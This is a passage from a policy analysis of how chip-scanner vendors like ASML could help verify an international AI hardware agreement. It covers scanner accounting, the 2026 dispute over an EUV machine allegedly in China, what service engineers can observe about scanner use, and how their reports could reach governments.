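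ASML should know which scanners it has delivered but never installed, unless a customer has installed one without its help. A list of those machines would be valuable at the start of an agreement. After that, sealing the crates would be more useful than relying on engineers. Nuclear inspectors already check seals to detect undeclared movement of material, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* explains, and inspectors could do the same for stored scanners.

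Buildings that engineers never enter are the hardest case. An engineer may know one clean room very well and not know what is in the next building. The vendor might get an indirect hint from spare parts orders, for example if a fab with four declared scanners kept ordering enough for five. But breakdowns are irregular, and a cautious owner could stockpile parts before the agreement began or buy them from dealers. A lack of suspicious orders would therefore be very weak evidence that no hidden scanner existed.

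### Reconciling machines built with machines known

The vendor does have one list that doesn't depend on its customers, which is the list of every scanner it has built. It can go through the serial numbers and give each machine one status, backed by dated evidence. Whatever is left over needs explaining:

unaccounted for = built − in service − delivered but not installed − returned − scrapped

Suppose a vendor has built 200 scanners of a certain type and can show that 188 are in service, 3 are still in crates, 5 have come back to its facilities and 3 have gone for scrap. That makes 199, so one is missing. Unlike service visits, this count helps check whether every scanner is accounted for, because a scanner stays on the vendor's list even if its owner never declares it. Investigators still won't know where the missing scanner is, but they will know its serial number and who had it last.

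The result is only as reliable as the evidence for each status. "In service" should mean that an engineer has seen the machine recently. If it means only that nobody has reported the machine gone, the vendor will count a stolen scanner as present. "Scrapped" also needs evidence, preferably from someone who watched the machine being destroyed, because parts from old machines can be valuable. Gilli and colleagues cite press reports that former ASML engineers, who studied older machines and their components, helped a Chinese laboratory produce an EUV prototype.

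A small team could check every EUV scanner one by one. ASML counted 314 in operation and 26 retired in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The scanners belong to a few large chipmakers that depend on ASML's engineers. They have also had little time to change owners. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) notes that all the lithography machines ASML had refurbished by late 2023 were DUV.

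DUV scanners are much harder to reconcile. If the 5,000 or so machines in use are about 95 percent of those ASML has sold, as its public figures indicate, the total sold is 5,000 / 0.95 ≈ 5,263, and about 263 are no longer active. At 96 percent, the number of inactive machines would be about 208, and at 94 percent about 319. A rounding error of one percentage point therefore changes the count by around 50 machines, more than enough to equip a covert fab. ASML's internal records must be more precise than this, but they would need to be almost perfectly accurate across 5,000 machines for the company to notice that a handful were missing.

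The long life of DUV scanners adds to the problem, because small gaps in the records accumulate. If 2 percent of scanners changed hands each year without the vendor finding out, and the vendor never corrected its records, it would lose track of 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent of them after ten years. ASML does know about the sales it handles itself. ASML (2026) reported selling 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025. It has no comparable figure for sales between other companies.

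Refurbishment can make it unclear what counts as one machine. According to Hofman, ASML has made every "new" PAS 5500 since 2009 from the core of an old one, sometimes converting it to a different model or wavelength. If the rebuilt machine gets a new serial number, someone has to retire the old number, or the vendor will look for a machine that no longer exists. The practice is spreading to newer equipment, and ASML's *Refurbished systems* now includes early machines from the TWINSCAN XT and NXT families, which include ASML's immersion scanners.

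An agreement on AI hardware could reduce the task by ignoring the oldest DUV machines and tracking only immersion scanners, though there are still many of those. According to the manufacturer's description in Moov's listing, which seems to date from around 2010, ASML had shipped more than 160. Adding the 343 that CTS thinks China has received since 2012 gives a minimum of about 500 worldwide, not counting deliveries to other countries in those years. Nikon would have to reconcile its own immersion scanners separately, since they aren't in ASML's production records.

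Outsiders can't use published totals to confirm where scanners are. WinFuture gives CTS's figures for the three more capable ASML models in China as 270, 22 and 6, which add up to 298, but puts the total at 296. It also notes that nobody can check the estimated purchases for 2024 and 2025 against ASML's published business data. A list of serial numbers with the last confirmed location of each scanner would resolve both questions, and only the vendor can compile one.

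Better rules could keep such a list accurate once it exists. For the AI chip supply chain, Scher and Thiergart suggest inventory audits and a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer and period in storage. The same duty could apply to scanners, so that a chipmaker selling one through a broker would have to report the buyer and the new address. But a chain of custody has to start from a known location, so somebody would first have to find the DUV scanners that have already had several owners.

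## The 2026 dispute over whether an EUV machine reached China

ASML makes all the world's EUV machines and has built only a few hundred, so it should find them easier to track than any other kind of scanner. But in June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that one of the machines might be in China. *The US says ASML’s top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) reports that ASML denied this. The United States has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, so somebody would have had to break the rules to get one there.

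The dispute is the nearest thing to a real test of how well a vendor knows where its scanners are. It shows what evidence a vendor can produce when challenged and how a suspicious government might respond. But it can't establish how accurate ASML's records are, because nobody has publicly shown that a machine is in China or independently confirmed that none is.

### ASML's answer

ASML's main evidence was a count of its machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg described an internal ASML presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to the presentation, none of the 314 EUV machines in operation or the 26 retired ones was in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of all 340.

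ASML also explained why it was so confident. Part of its argument, as summarised in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), is that an EUV machine is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing, so it would be close to impossible to move one unnoticed, let alone run it. ASML's own staff do this servicing. ASML also monitors the machines online and says it can detect automatically when one loses its connection. Finally, it says that customers couldn't move a machine themselves because only ASML can transport such sensitive equipment.

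Chief executive Christophe Fouquet had made similar claims before the allegation became public. In an early May interview, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly* (2026), the interviewer asked him about reports that former ASML engineers in China had reverse-engineered the company's machines. According to the text AIChief republished, Fouquet replied that ASML knew the location of every EUV machine it had shipped. He said each machine was either still in use by a customer and tracked by ASML, or had been dismantled and returned to ASML.

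Fouquet added that ASML had nobody in China with EUV training. When the restrictions came in, the company completely separated staff who could access EUV technology, documents and training from staff who couldn't. This protects the technology, but it also gives ASML's engineers in China no reason to go near a hidden EUV machine. They might well recognise one if they saw it, but its owner could keep them out of the building. ASML's confidence that there is no EUV machine in China therefore comes almost entirely from what its staff see in other countries.

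ASML's statements differ in what they claim. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) reports that ASML told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". This would still be true if a customer or dealer had sent a machine there, and it seems to leave out ordinary parts that fit both EUV and DUV machines. The title of the presentation claims only that ASML found no sign of a machine. Fouquet went further in the interview, saying that "there is no EUV machine in China", but he presumably meant machines built by ASML, which would exclude the EUV prototype that former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build in Shenzhen.

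### The American case

Senior US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence of shipments of EUV-related parts and transport equipment to China, and indications that ASML was not acting in good faith. They refused to show the evidence because it was sensitive. According to Gore-Langton, the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any proof that a machine was in China. ASML denied making the shipments. The Economist reports that ASML repeatedly asked for evidence and received none, and that some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

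The officials described evidence about parts and equipment, while Lutnick was concerned about a machine. Gilli and colleagues point out that China might have obtained a full scanner, major subsystems or only components. ASML's count would reveal a missing scanner but not a missing component. An EUV machine has 100,000 components, according to Tom's Hardware, so 340 machines contain about 34 million, not counting spares. Many industry experts told The Economist that a whole machine was highly unlikely to have reached China, but some thought components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Both sides could therefore be partly right, if all 340 machines are where ASML says they are and some EUV parts are in China.

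Transport equipment would more strongly suggest a whole machine, since there is little reason to import it without something to carry. But the officials did not publicly describe the equipment, and ASML's DUV scanners also need special handling. Others suggested to The Economist that the American complaint was more likely about ASML's DUV exports, most of which are legal.

Stray parts would matter less to an agreement on AI hardware than a working machine would, at least at first. Gilli and colleagues argue that physical access could help Chinese firms learn about components and subsystems, and could reveal some design choices. It would not give them experience in making everything work together, relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine at a competitive scale. Tom's Hardware goes further, saying that building an EUV machine from spare or scrap parts is impossible.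 Still, parts could help China develop its own scanner, which no foreign vendor could track. Fouquet's argument in May that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine without having one is true of copying a complete system, but someone can learn a good deal about a component by taking it apart.

### What each of ASML's claims rests on

Only some of ASML's claims depend on engineers being in the fab. The others depend on data connections, on how hard the machines are to transport, or on company paperwork.

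| ASML's claim | Main basis | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 314 machines are in operation, none in China | Engineers' presence, with ASML's records | Serial numbers on the machines, in fabs outside China |
| A machine can't run for long without ASML | Engineers' work and ASML's supply of parts | Service records, though not whether someone else has learned to do the work |
| ASML would notice a machine going offline | Remote data | Logs of lost connections and what ASML did about each |
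| Customers can't move a machine without ASML | Logistics | Cargo and customs records |
| 26 machines are retired, none in China | Records of dismantling and returns | Whatever remains of the machines |
| ASML has nobody in China with EUV training | Personnel records | Training and access logs, though not what former staff know |
| ASML has shipped no EUV parts to China | Shipping records | ASML's export records, though not what its suppliers shipped |

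The claim about the 314 working machines is the strongest because it would be hard to fake. If a machine vanished, ASML's resident engineers and the chipmaker's own staff would know. A cover-up would need all of them to keep quiet, and some would probably have changed employers by now. Even an outsider who distrusts ASML's management might find this persuasive.

Remote data covers the hours when no engineer is at the machine, but a lost connection shows only that something has changed, not where the machine is. Machines presumably also go offline for innocent reasons, such as a network fault or a long repair, so somebody has to go and look, which might take minutes in a fab with resident engineers. Outsiders would find the data hard to use by themselves, because ASML collects it and would have to explain each gap.

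Tom's Hardware argues that nobody could intercept an EUV shipment without causing an international scandal. This argument works better against theft than against a secret sale, because an owner willing to sell could take a machine apart and ship it in smaller consignments under false descriptions. The buyer would then have to reassemble it without ASML, which is probably a bigger obstacle than shipping it. That obstacle is a little less reassuring because former ASML engineers reportedly worked on the Shenzhen prototype. ASML says it can't control where former employees work, although confidentiality agreements still bind them.

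The count is least certain for the 26 retired machines, about 8 percent of the total, because they need no servicing and send no data. A dismantled machine is also easier to ship than a working one. Fouquet said that dismantled machines had come back to ASML, so the evidence should be in ASML's warehouses and scrap records. But knowing that a machine came back doesn't establish what happened to each of its modules afterwards. If EUV parts did reach China from ASML's machines, the retired ones are a more likely source than those still printing chips.

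### Why the count did not settle the matter

ASML had a lot to lose if a machine turned out to be missing. DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025, according to The Economist, and Congress was already considering the MATCH Act, which would further restrict those exports. ASML's shares fell after Bloomberg's report. Outsiders therefore have to consider whether ASML would have presented the same count even if a machine had been missing, because its records were wrong or because it was lying.

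The answer determines how much the count is worth. Let *p* be the probability an outsider gives to an ASML machine being in China before hearing the count, and *f* the probability that ASML would report nothing missing even if one were there. If ASML always reports nothing missing when that is true, then after hearing the count the probability should be:

p × f / (p × f + 1 − p)

Suppose two people start at 5 percent. One mostly trusts ASML and sets *f* at 20 percent, which lowers the probability to about 1 percent. The other thinks ASML would say the same thing whatever the facts, so *f* is 100 percent and the probability stays at 5 percent. The officials who accused ASML of bad faith were close to the second person's view. A longer or more detailed document from ASML would not have changed their minds unless they could check its contents themselves.

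The US government was not a neutral accuser either, and outsiders couldn't verify its claim or ASML's. Gore-Langton notes that Washington had previously voiced suspicions about EUV machines reaching China, also without producing evidence. According to The Economist, some European officials and executives worry that the Trump administration wants to pressure ASML into moving more of its business to America.

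A more specific allegation would have been much easier to test. If Washington had given ASML a serial number, an engineer could have gone to that machine's fab and checked whether it was there. An address in China or a photograph might also have helped. Governments often have good reasons to withhold such details, which can reveal how they were obtained. But without any details, ASML had to show that none of its EUV machines was in China, which Bloomberg described as having to prove a negative.

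The Dutch government was in the best position to check, since it licenses ASML's exports. Its foreign ministry told Reuters that it enforces the rules very strictly and "steps in where necessary". Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026) reports that on 19 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called the controls "ontzettend robuust" (incredibly robust) and said the Dutch state was taking no action at that point. On 2 July he told The Economist that the government was not investigating the claim, but would if there were something to investigate. The Dutch were therefore waiting for evidence that the Americans wouldn't share. A Dutch investigation might not have convinced Washington, because ASML is the most valuable listed company in the Netherlands.

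Gilli and colleagues wrote in late July that no supporting evidence was public. By early December, no outside check of ASML's count and no Dutch customs inquiry had come to light. Public debate had largely moved on to the MATCH Act, which Sjoerdsma told parliament went "far, far too far", as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. Fouquet was still giving the same assurance, telling the programme *Future Proof* that ASML knows the location and operating status of every EUV machine, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

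### How an outsider could check the count

Nobody can search every building in China for a machine the size of a bus, but inspectors could test the claim without entering the country. If all 340 machines in ASML's count are somewhere else, none of them is in China. Inspectors would visit the fabs that have EUV machines, in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where the governments have their own reasons to cooperate.

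Inspectors would have to see every machine, because a small random sample would probably not reveal that one was missing. A team checking ten machines a day would need only about 32 working days, plus travel, for the 314 in operation. Each machine weighs 180 tonnes, so an owner could hardly fly one to another fab to have it counted twice. Retired machines would take longer, because inspectors would need to find their remains or see convincing proof that they were destroyed.

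Inspectors would also need to confirm the total without relying on ASML. If ASML had built 341 machines but listed only 340, all 340 checks would succeed without revealing the missing one. Dutch export licences could help, since the foreign ministry says that exporting any equipment on its control lists requires a licence. Machines that never left the European Union might not appear in the licence records, but their buyers should have purchase records.

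A successful check would not establish whether EUV parts had reached China or how far China's own prototype had progressed. Inspectors also could not check immersion scanners in the same way. China legally owns hundreds of these, so an inspector would have to count them inside Chinese fabs, with the owners' permission.

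## What engineers can confirm about how a scanner is used

Even a perfect count of China's immersion scanners would not show what they print. A record of a scanner's use can be out of date the same day, while a record of its location stays useful for months, because the owner can change what the scanner makes just by loading a different mask and a different recipe, the program that tells the machine how to expose each wafer. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article on how Chinese chipmakers get around export controls, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) call it trivial to change a machine's application after installation, and they want officials to keep checking after a machine is installed.

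An engineer can usually tell whether a scanner is running, and can often find out how many wafers it exposes. It is harder to judge how fine the patterns are, and harder still to learn which product the fab is making and who ordered it. An agreement on AI hardware would depend most on knowing the product and the customer.

### Whether the scanner is running

Service engineers learn how a scanner is used largely through maintaining it. They see how parts have worn, error records are dated, and the laser counts its pulses because some of its components last for only a limited number. *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure* (Berghuis, 2017), a master's thesis written at ASML, used a year of the company's records of errors on three immersion scanner models at customers' sites, with the hours of unplanned downtime that each error caused. The thesis left out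 the records of rejected wafers and abandoned batches because they were inconsistent. ASML evidently knew a good deal about when its customers' machines stopped, but less about how the wafers turned out.

If an owner has declared a scanner shut down, fresh wear or a recent error report contradicts the declaration. Finding the scanner idle is much weaker evidence that it has been shut down, since the fab has to stop it for maintenance and may restart it as soon as the engineer leaves. Visits can also be far apart. Graphien, an anonymous industry veteran, writes in *Lithography* that ASML's immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance.

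### How many wafers it exposes

A scanner's exposure counter records use even when no vendor engineer is present. An engineer who reads it in March and again in April can work out how many exposures were made in between. ASML's performance-monitoring software presumably relies on a similar measure of output. The exposure count is much higher than the number of finished wafers, because each wafer needs many exposures.

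As an illustration, take a scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs for 80 percent of the day:

250 × 24 × 0.8 = 4,800 wafer exposures a day

Over 30 days its counter would rise by 144,000. *Photolithography Control System* (2024) gives up to 30 layers for a single wafer. The number of finished wafers depends on how many of its exposures each wafer gets on this scanner:

4,800 / 30 = 160 finished wafers a day

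4,800 / 10 = 480 finished wafers a day

The counter alone therefore leaves the fab's output uncertain by a factor of three. If each wafer yielded 20 working AI chips, the fab could be making between 3,200 and 9,600 of them a day. The counter would also read 4,800 if the wafers held only phone chips and the fab made no AI chips.

An engineer can't easily narrow this range, because it depends on both the product and how the fab divides layers among its scanners. Suppose three identical scanners split a 30-layer process equally, and each makes 4,800 wafer exposures a day. Each scanner exposes every wafer ten times, so the fab finishes 480 wafers a day. Someone who calculated 480 for each scanner and added the results would get 1,440. Adding the three counters and dividing by 30 gives the correct total, but that requires readings from every scanner in the fab, and an ASML engineer would have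 no reason to read the counter on a Nikon machine. Some exposures also add nothing to output, because fabs run test wafers and repeat layers that came out badly.

It also matters whether the counter counts wafers or fields. *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems* (Hendriks, van der Meer and Oortwijn, 2022) describes tests at ASML in which a scanner printed 96 full-size fields on a wafer and 125 narrower ones. For the same 4,800 wafers, a field counter would show 460,800 in the first case and 600,000 in the second. The engineer would know the difference, but an official reading the number in a service report might not.

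A counter can at least put an upper limit on how many finished wafers the scanner contributed to. If it shows 4,800 exposures a day and every wafer needs ten or more on this scanner, the scanner can't have contributed to more than 480 finished wafers a day. An agreement could also limit exposures directly, which would make this calculation unnecessary. The owner might reset the counter or replace the computer that holds it, so engineers would have to keep their earlier readings.

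### How fine the patterns are

A scanner's model limits what it can be used for, but engineers can rarely tell its actual use from the model alone. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes an immersion scanner for printing layers just above the most sensitive ones, in both advanced and mature chips. An engineer could therefore find this machine doing much the same job in a fab that makes either kind of chip.

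Overlay is a better clue. It is how accurately the scanner lines up a new layer with the ones beneath it, and it is the measure US export rules use to decide which scanners China may buy. Graphien explains that at today's feature sizes, overlay separates mature chips, above 28 nm, from advanced ones. Multi-patterning makes overlay more important still, because each extra exposure can add misalignment. Engineers hear about overlay because restoring it is part of their job. A customer who complains about an error of one nanometre is probably making advanced chips. But the complaint is only grounds for suspicion, because the fab may hold all its machines to the maker's specification or be preparing for a process it hasn't started yet.

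Multi-patterning is hard to recognise from the scanner. The fab normally takes the wafer away for other steps between exposures, and when the wafer comes back it looks like any other wafer due for its next layer. A fab that does a lot of multi-patterning also needs more machines for etching and adding material, but an engineer confined to the scanner area may never see them.

The US Commerce Department already asks suppliers to watch for orders of advanced equipment from fabs whose declared technology doesn't require it. This is one of the warning signs the department issued in December 2024, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) summarises. A field engineer could notice the same mismatch in installed machines.

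An ASML engineer might be the only outsider to see a Chinese-made scanner that a fab is testing in the next bay. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often set up a domestic tool right beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both. SMIC and other fabs have bought Chinese-made scanners and are testing them, though they still run production on ASML's, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

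### Which product, and for whom

An engineer who correctly concludes that a fab is making 7 nm chips can't tell from that alone what the chips are for. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC has used processes of that class for a phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, and an AI chip, the Ascend 910B. The first such SMIC chip to become public was for mining bitcoin, and is described in TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. TechInsights identified the process by examining the finished chip, which a service engineer doesn't get to do.

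The mask carries the pattern, but the fab has no reason to let a repair engineer examine one. Each mask also shows only one layer, and its features are too small to see by eye. Engineers can come across recipes more easily. Hendriks and colleagues explain that ASML's customers write their own recipes, for example to make processors or memory. To see how recipes affect the machine, they ran six batches of wafers and recorded the messages between 32 software components for about an hour. The batch that used two masks was recognizable by a repeating pattern as the machine swapped masks. Changing the field size altered the behaviour of only one component.

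So somebody with the right logs could tell roughly how many masks a job uses and how large its fields are without seeing the design. That isn't enough to identify the product. Hendriks and colleagues already knew the recipes and were testing a way to compare software, not trying to work out what an unknown customer was making. Field size is also a limited clue, because one large AI chip can take up most of a field, but so can several phone chips.

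A field engineer would rarely attempt this kind of analysis. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (2022) reports that a lithography machine can record thousands of kinds of event, and millions of events in a fairly short time. An engineer fixing a stopped machine looks for the entries about the fault. Analysts at the vendor are better placed to do the analysis because they receive machine data that even the fabs can't see, according to *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026).

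Job names could reveal more. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) describes a Bosch fab with 500 machines and 2,159 recipes. The record of each processing step there names the recipe, and recipes are specific to products. Anyone who knew how Bosch named its recipes could identify the product from the name on the screen. Most visitors could not interpret the name, but they might infer from a new one that the fab had started a new job.

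Chipmakers guard this information even when they share data for research. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) uses a log of 10,865 processing steps from a Seagate factory, but the log includes no product, recipe or yield details. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) replaces the names of process steps to keep them confidential. An engineer at the machine may see the real names. But once owners knew that engineers were reporting the names, they could rename every recipe, and the evidence would lose most of its value.

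Applications specialists probably know more than other vendor employees about how a scanner is used. ASML says they gather information with customers and use it to adapt its products to what those customers need to produce. That must involve discussing particular layers and tolerances, which someone replacing a pump never has to do. But a specialist can fix a badly printed layer without knowing who will buy the chip, and has a duty to the customer to keep what they discuss confidential.

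Sometimes a fab doesn't know who its chips are for. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC by going through other Chinese companies, because TSMC's checks on the end customer were weak. TSMC had the masks and had printed every layer, so an engineer who only repairs the scanner is unlikely to be better able to identify the end customer.

### Two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge

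Two cases from China suggest how useful these clues would be in practice. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described two neighbouring SMIC fabs connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab works on advanced chips for AI and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell it. The other is not on the list and can import equipment on the grounds that it runs only older processes. TrendForce notes that export controls bar the less advanced immersion scanners only for particular Chinese companies, so the same scanner could be legal in one building and illegal in the other.

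Patel and colleagues argue that the bridge makes the two buildings effectively one fab, so the listed building can use machines that only the other could buy. Their evidence is the bridge and SMIC's obvious incentive to use it, which is suggestive but not proof. They don't cite anyone who saw wafers cross or give a response from SMIC.

An engineer servicing a scanner in the unlisted building would probably have seen the track. The track might not have seemed unusual, since large fabs have tracks all over the ceiling and the wafers travel in closed boxes. The engineer could have noticed that the customer wanted tighter overlay than an older process needs. With luck, the engineer might also have heard staff mention work for the other building.

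The counter could have provided better evidence, but only together with a declaration. Suppose the unlisted building had one scanner and a declared output of 300 finished wafers a day at ten exposures each, or 3,000 exposures a day. If the counter showed 4,800, test wafers and repeated layers might explain some of the other 1,800, but hardly all. The engineer would know only the 4,800 and wouldn't realise that anything was wrong, so somebody else would have to compare it with the declaration.

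The warning signs that the Commerce Department published five weeks after the article avoid this problem. As Trade Compliance Resource Hub explains, a fab with a physical connection to an advanced fab, such as a bridge, now counts as part of the same facility unless the supplier obtains an official opinion resolving the concern. Nobody has to establish what crosses the bridge. An engineer could easily confirm that a bridge exists, although satellite images might confirm it more cheaply. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule.

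It wouldn't catch every arrangement of this kind. Patel and colleagues also suspect Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company, of planning to share equipment with PXW, a listed chipmaker across the street. Without a bridge, the two could send wafers over by van, and an engineer at a Pengjin scanner would have little chance of finding out.

### Older scanners with parts from elsewhere

The second case became public in December 2025. Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Chinese fabs making advanced phone and AI chips had improved the performance of their ASML scanners. The fabs rely on older models such as the NXT:1980i because ASML can't sell them its best scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that the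 fabs bought wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China, and independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed the parts. Tom's Hardware names SMIC among the fabs but includes no reply from SMIC or ASML.

An ASML engineer who later worked on the wafer stage, which carries the wafer beneath the lens, would very likely have noticed that it had been replaced. The stage is a major assembly that needs careful calibration, and its serial number wouldn't match ASML's records. An engineer who came to fix a cooling fault might have seen nothing unusual.

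A service engineer can notice a strange part more easily than determine what it is for. Tom's Hardware points out that distinguishing a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade is technically and legally difficult, particularly when third parties do the work. For example, replacing a worn-out stage with a second-hand one of the original type would improve a scanner's overlay, as an upgrade would. The engineer could report with confidence that someone else had replaced the stage, but could only suspect that the owner wanted to exceed the machine's original performance.

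Analysts would find it hard to establish even the replacement from data alone. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems* tries to detect from ASML's data when someone has changed a scanner's wafer table, the surface on which the wafer rests. It had only 64 confirmed swaps to learn from and no confirmed examples of machines without one, and the signals in the data didn't always match the real swaps. An engineer can check much more easily by opening the machine and reading a serial number.

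The owner of an altered scanner might keep ASML away from it, and the December 2024 warning signs make this more likely. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, these signs include a request to service a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, if that use would normally need a licence. Suppliers therefore have a reason to look for altered parts, which may discourage owners from calling them.

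Some owners may call anyway when they have no other way to get a machine running. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeats a claim from The National Interest that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML scanner while trying to copy it and then had to ask ASML for support. The claim rests on unnamed sources and may not be true. If it is true, whoever responded could probably tell that someone had taken the machine apart.

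Neither discovery would have shown that a scanner was making AI chips, because better overlay helps just as much with phone processors, and the Financial Times described the fabs as making both AI chips and phone processors.

### What an engineer could put in a statement

The table sorts claims that an engineer might make about a scanner in a declared fab, assuming the engineer is honest and has visited at least twice.

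| Claim | Basis | How far it can go |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner was running between my visits | Counter, wear, dated errors | Confident |
| It exposed about 144,000 wafers in that time | Two counter readings | Confident, unless someone reset the counter |
| Someone other than the vendor replaced the wafer stage | Serial number and service records | Confident, if the engineer worked on the stage |
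| A wafer track leads to the next building | Direct sight | Confident, if the engineer saw where it goes |
| The fab prints finer patterns than it declared | Overlay demands, nearby machines | Suspicion |
| The new stage was meant as an upgrade | Type of part, improved overlay | Suspicion |
| The scanner processes wafers from the next building | Unexplained exposures, staff remarks | Suspicion |
| The chips are for AI | Nothing an engineer normally sees | Not at all |
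| A particular company ordered them | Nothing an engineer normally sees | Not at all |
| The scanner has made no AI chips | Nothing that covers the time between visits | Not at all |

An honest owner would most want an engineer to confirm the last claim, but it is the hardest to support. An engineer who spends eight hours a month at a scanner is there for about 1 percent of the time. Even if every job name on those days belonged to a phone chip, the owner could have run AI chips on other days. The counter would include the AI chip wafers in its total without distinguishing them from the rest.

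## How an engineer's knowledge could reach a government or treaty body

An engineer who finds an unfamiliar wafer stage in a scanner normally tells only their employer. Service reports are commercial records, and neither governments nor treaty bodies have an automatic right to see them. Several people would have to pass a report on before an official abroad could read it, and sharing it would have to be legal in at least two countries.

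### From the service report to a treaty body

The engineer decides what to write down. A service report describes a fault and its repair, so it has no obvious place for a remark about a strange machine in the next bay. The customer may also read the report, and an engineer who has to come back next month has a reason to leave out anything awkward. A local manager can then reword or delay the report. None of this has to be dishonest, because the report's purpose is to get the scanner running again.

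The report then goes into the vendor's service database. The people who run the database decide what it records and who can search it. A remark typed into a comments box may go unread because nobody at headquarters has a reason to look for it. The customer can also restrict what data leaves the fab, so the copy at headquarters may lack the relevant part.

If somebody does notice the remark, it should go to the compliance office, whose staff make sure the vendor obeys export law. They will want to know whether the company may legally keep servicing the machine, a narrower question than whether a country's declaration is complete. ASML seems unlikely to volunteer more than the law requires. In November 2025 it told the Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025), which published the correspondence, that it never shares information about customers. It also argued that a supplier can't judge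 whether a particular Chinese chipmaker should come under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments.

From a Dutch vendor, an engineer's information would next go to the licensing authority. Exporters of advanced chipmaking equipment apply to Dutch Customs for licences, and the trade minister is responsible for the rules (Baker McKenzie, 2023). The officials have many other cases. In answers published by Nieuwsuur (2025), the foreign ministry said that in the five years to October 2025 it had granted 740 licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Another 41 companies held global licences, which cover repeated exports, so they might not need to discuss each shipment with officials. Some of these licences name no end users, in which case the exporter does part of the checking.

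The Dutch government could pass what it learned to other governments. After the EUV allegation, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands regularly exchanges export-control information with partner countries, including the United States, but he wouldn't say publicly what it had shared (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). A treaty body would probably also depend on what the Dutch government chose to send. The government could summarise a report, delay it or withhold it to protect the vendor, the engineer or its relations with China.

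Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, states report their exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it. They collect this information from their companies. The protocol doesn't require states to report what the suppliers' technicians see after the equipment is exported.

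A simple calculation shows which of these steps matters most. Suppose the engineer, the local manager, the compliance office and the licensing authority would each pass on a troubling observation nine times out of ten. The chance that it gets through all four is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent

If the compliance office has no legal duty to report and passes on only one observation in ten, the chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 7 percent. Training that got engineers to write down everything would raise it only to about 8 percent. A legal duty that got the compliance office to pass on nine in ten, the same rate as the other steps, would bring it back to 66 percent.

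### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Chipmakers use confidentiality clauses to stop vendors from repeating what their engineers see. The clauses in ASML's service contracts aren't public, but such agreements commonly allow a company to make disclosures required by law. A vendor may therefore be able to report what its engineers see when the law requires it, but not voluntarily.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 makes much the same distinction. It leaves in place any rule that requires companies to give information to the authorities in the public interest. It also protects people who reveal wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

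These exceptions would cover many breaches of export law but not everything an AI agreement might need. For example, a chipmaker that moves an old scanner between two of its own buildings may not be breaking any law. Even if the move violated a treaty, an engineer who reported it might have no legal protection until governments wrote the treaty's rules into national law.

Chinese law can also punish a disclosure that European law would excuse. Since 2021, illegally giving trade secrets to a foreign organisation has been a specific offence under China's Criminal Law, with up to five years in prison and more in serious cases. A recipe name or a fab's output could easily be a trade secret.

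### What exporters have to tell their governments

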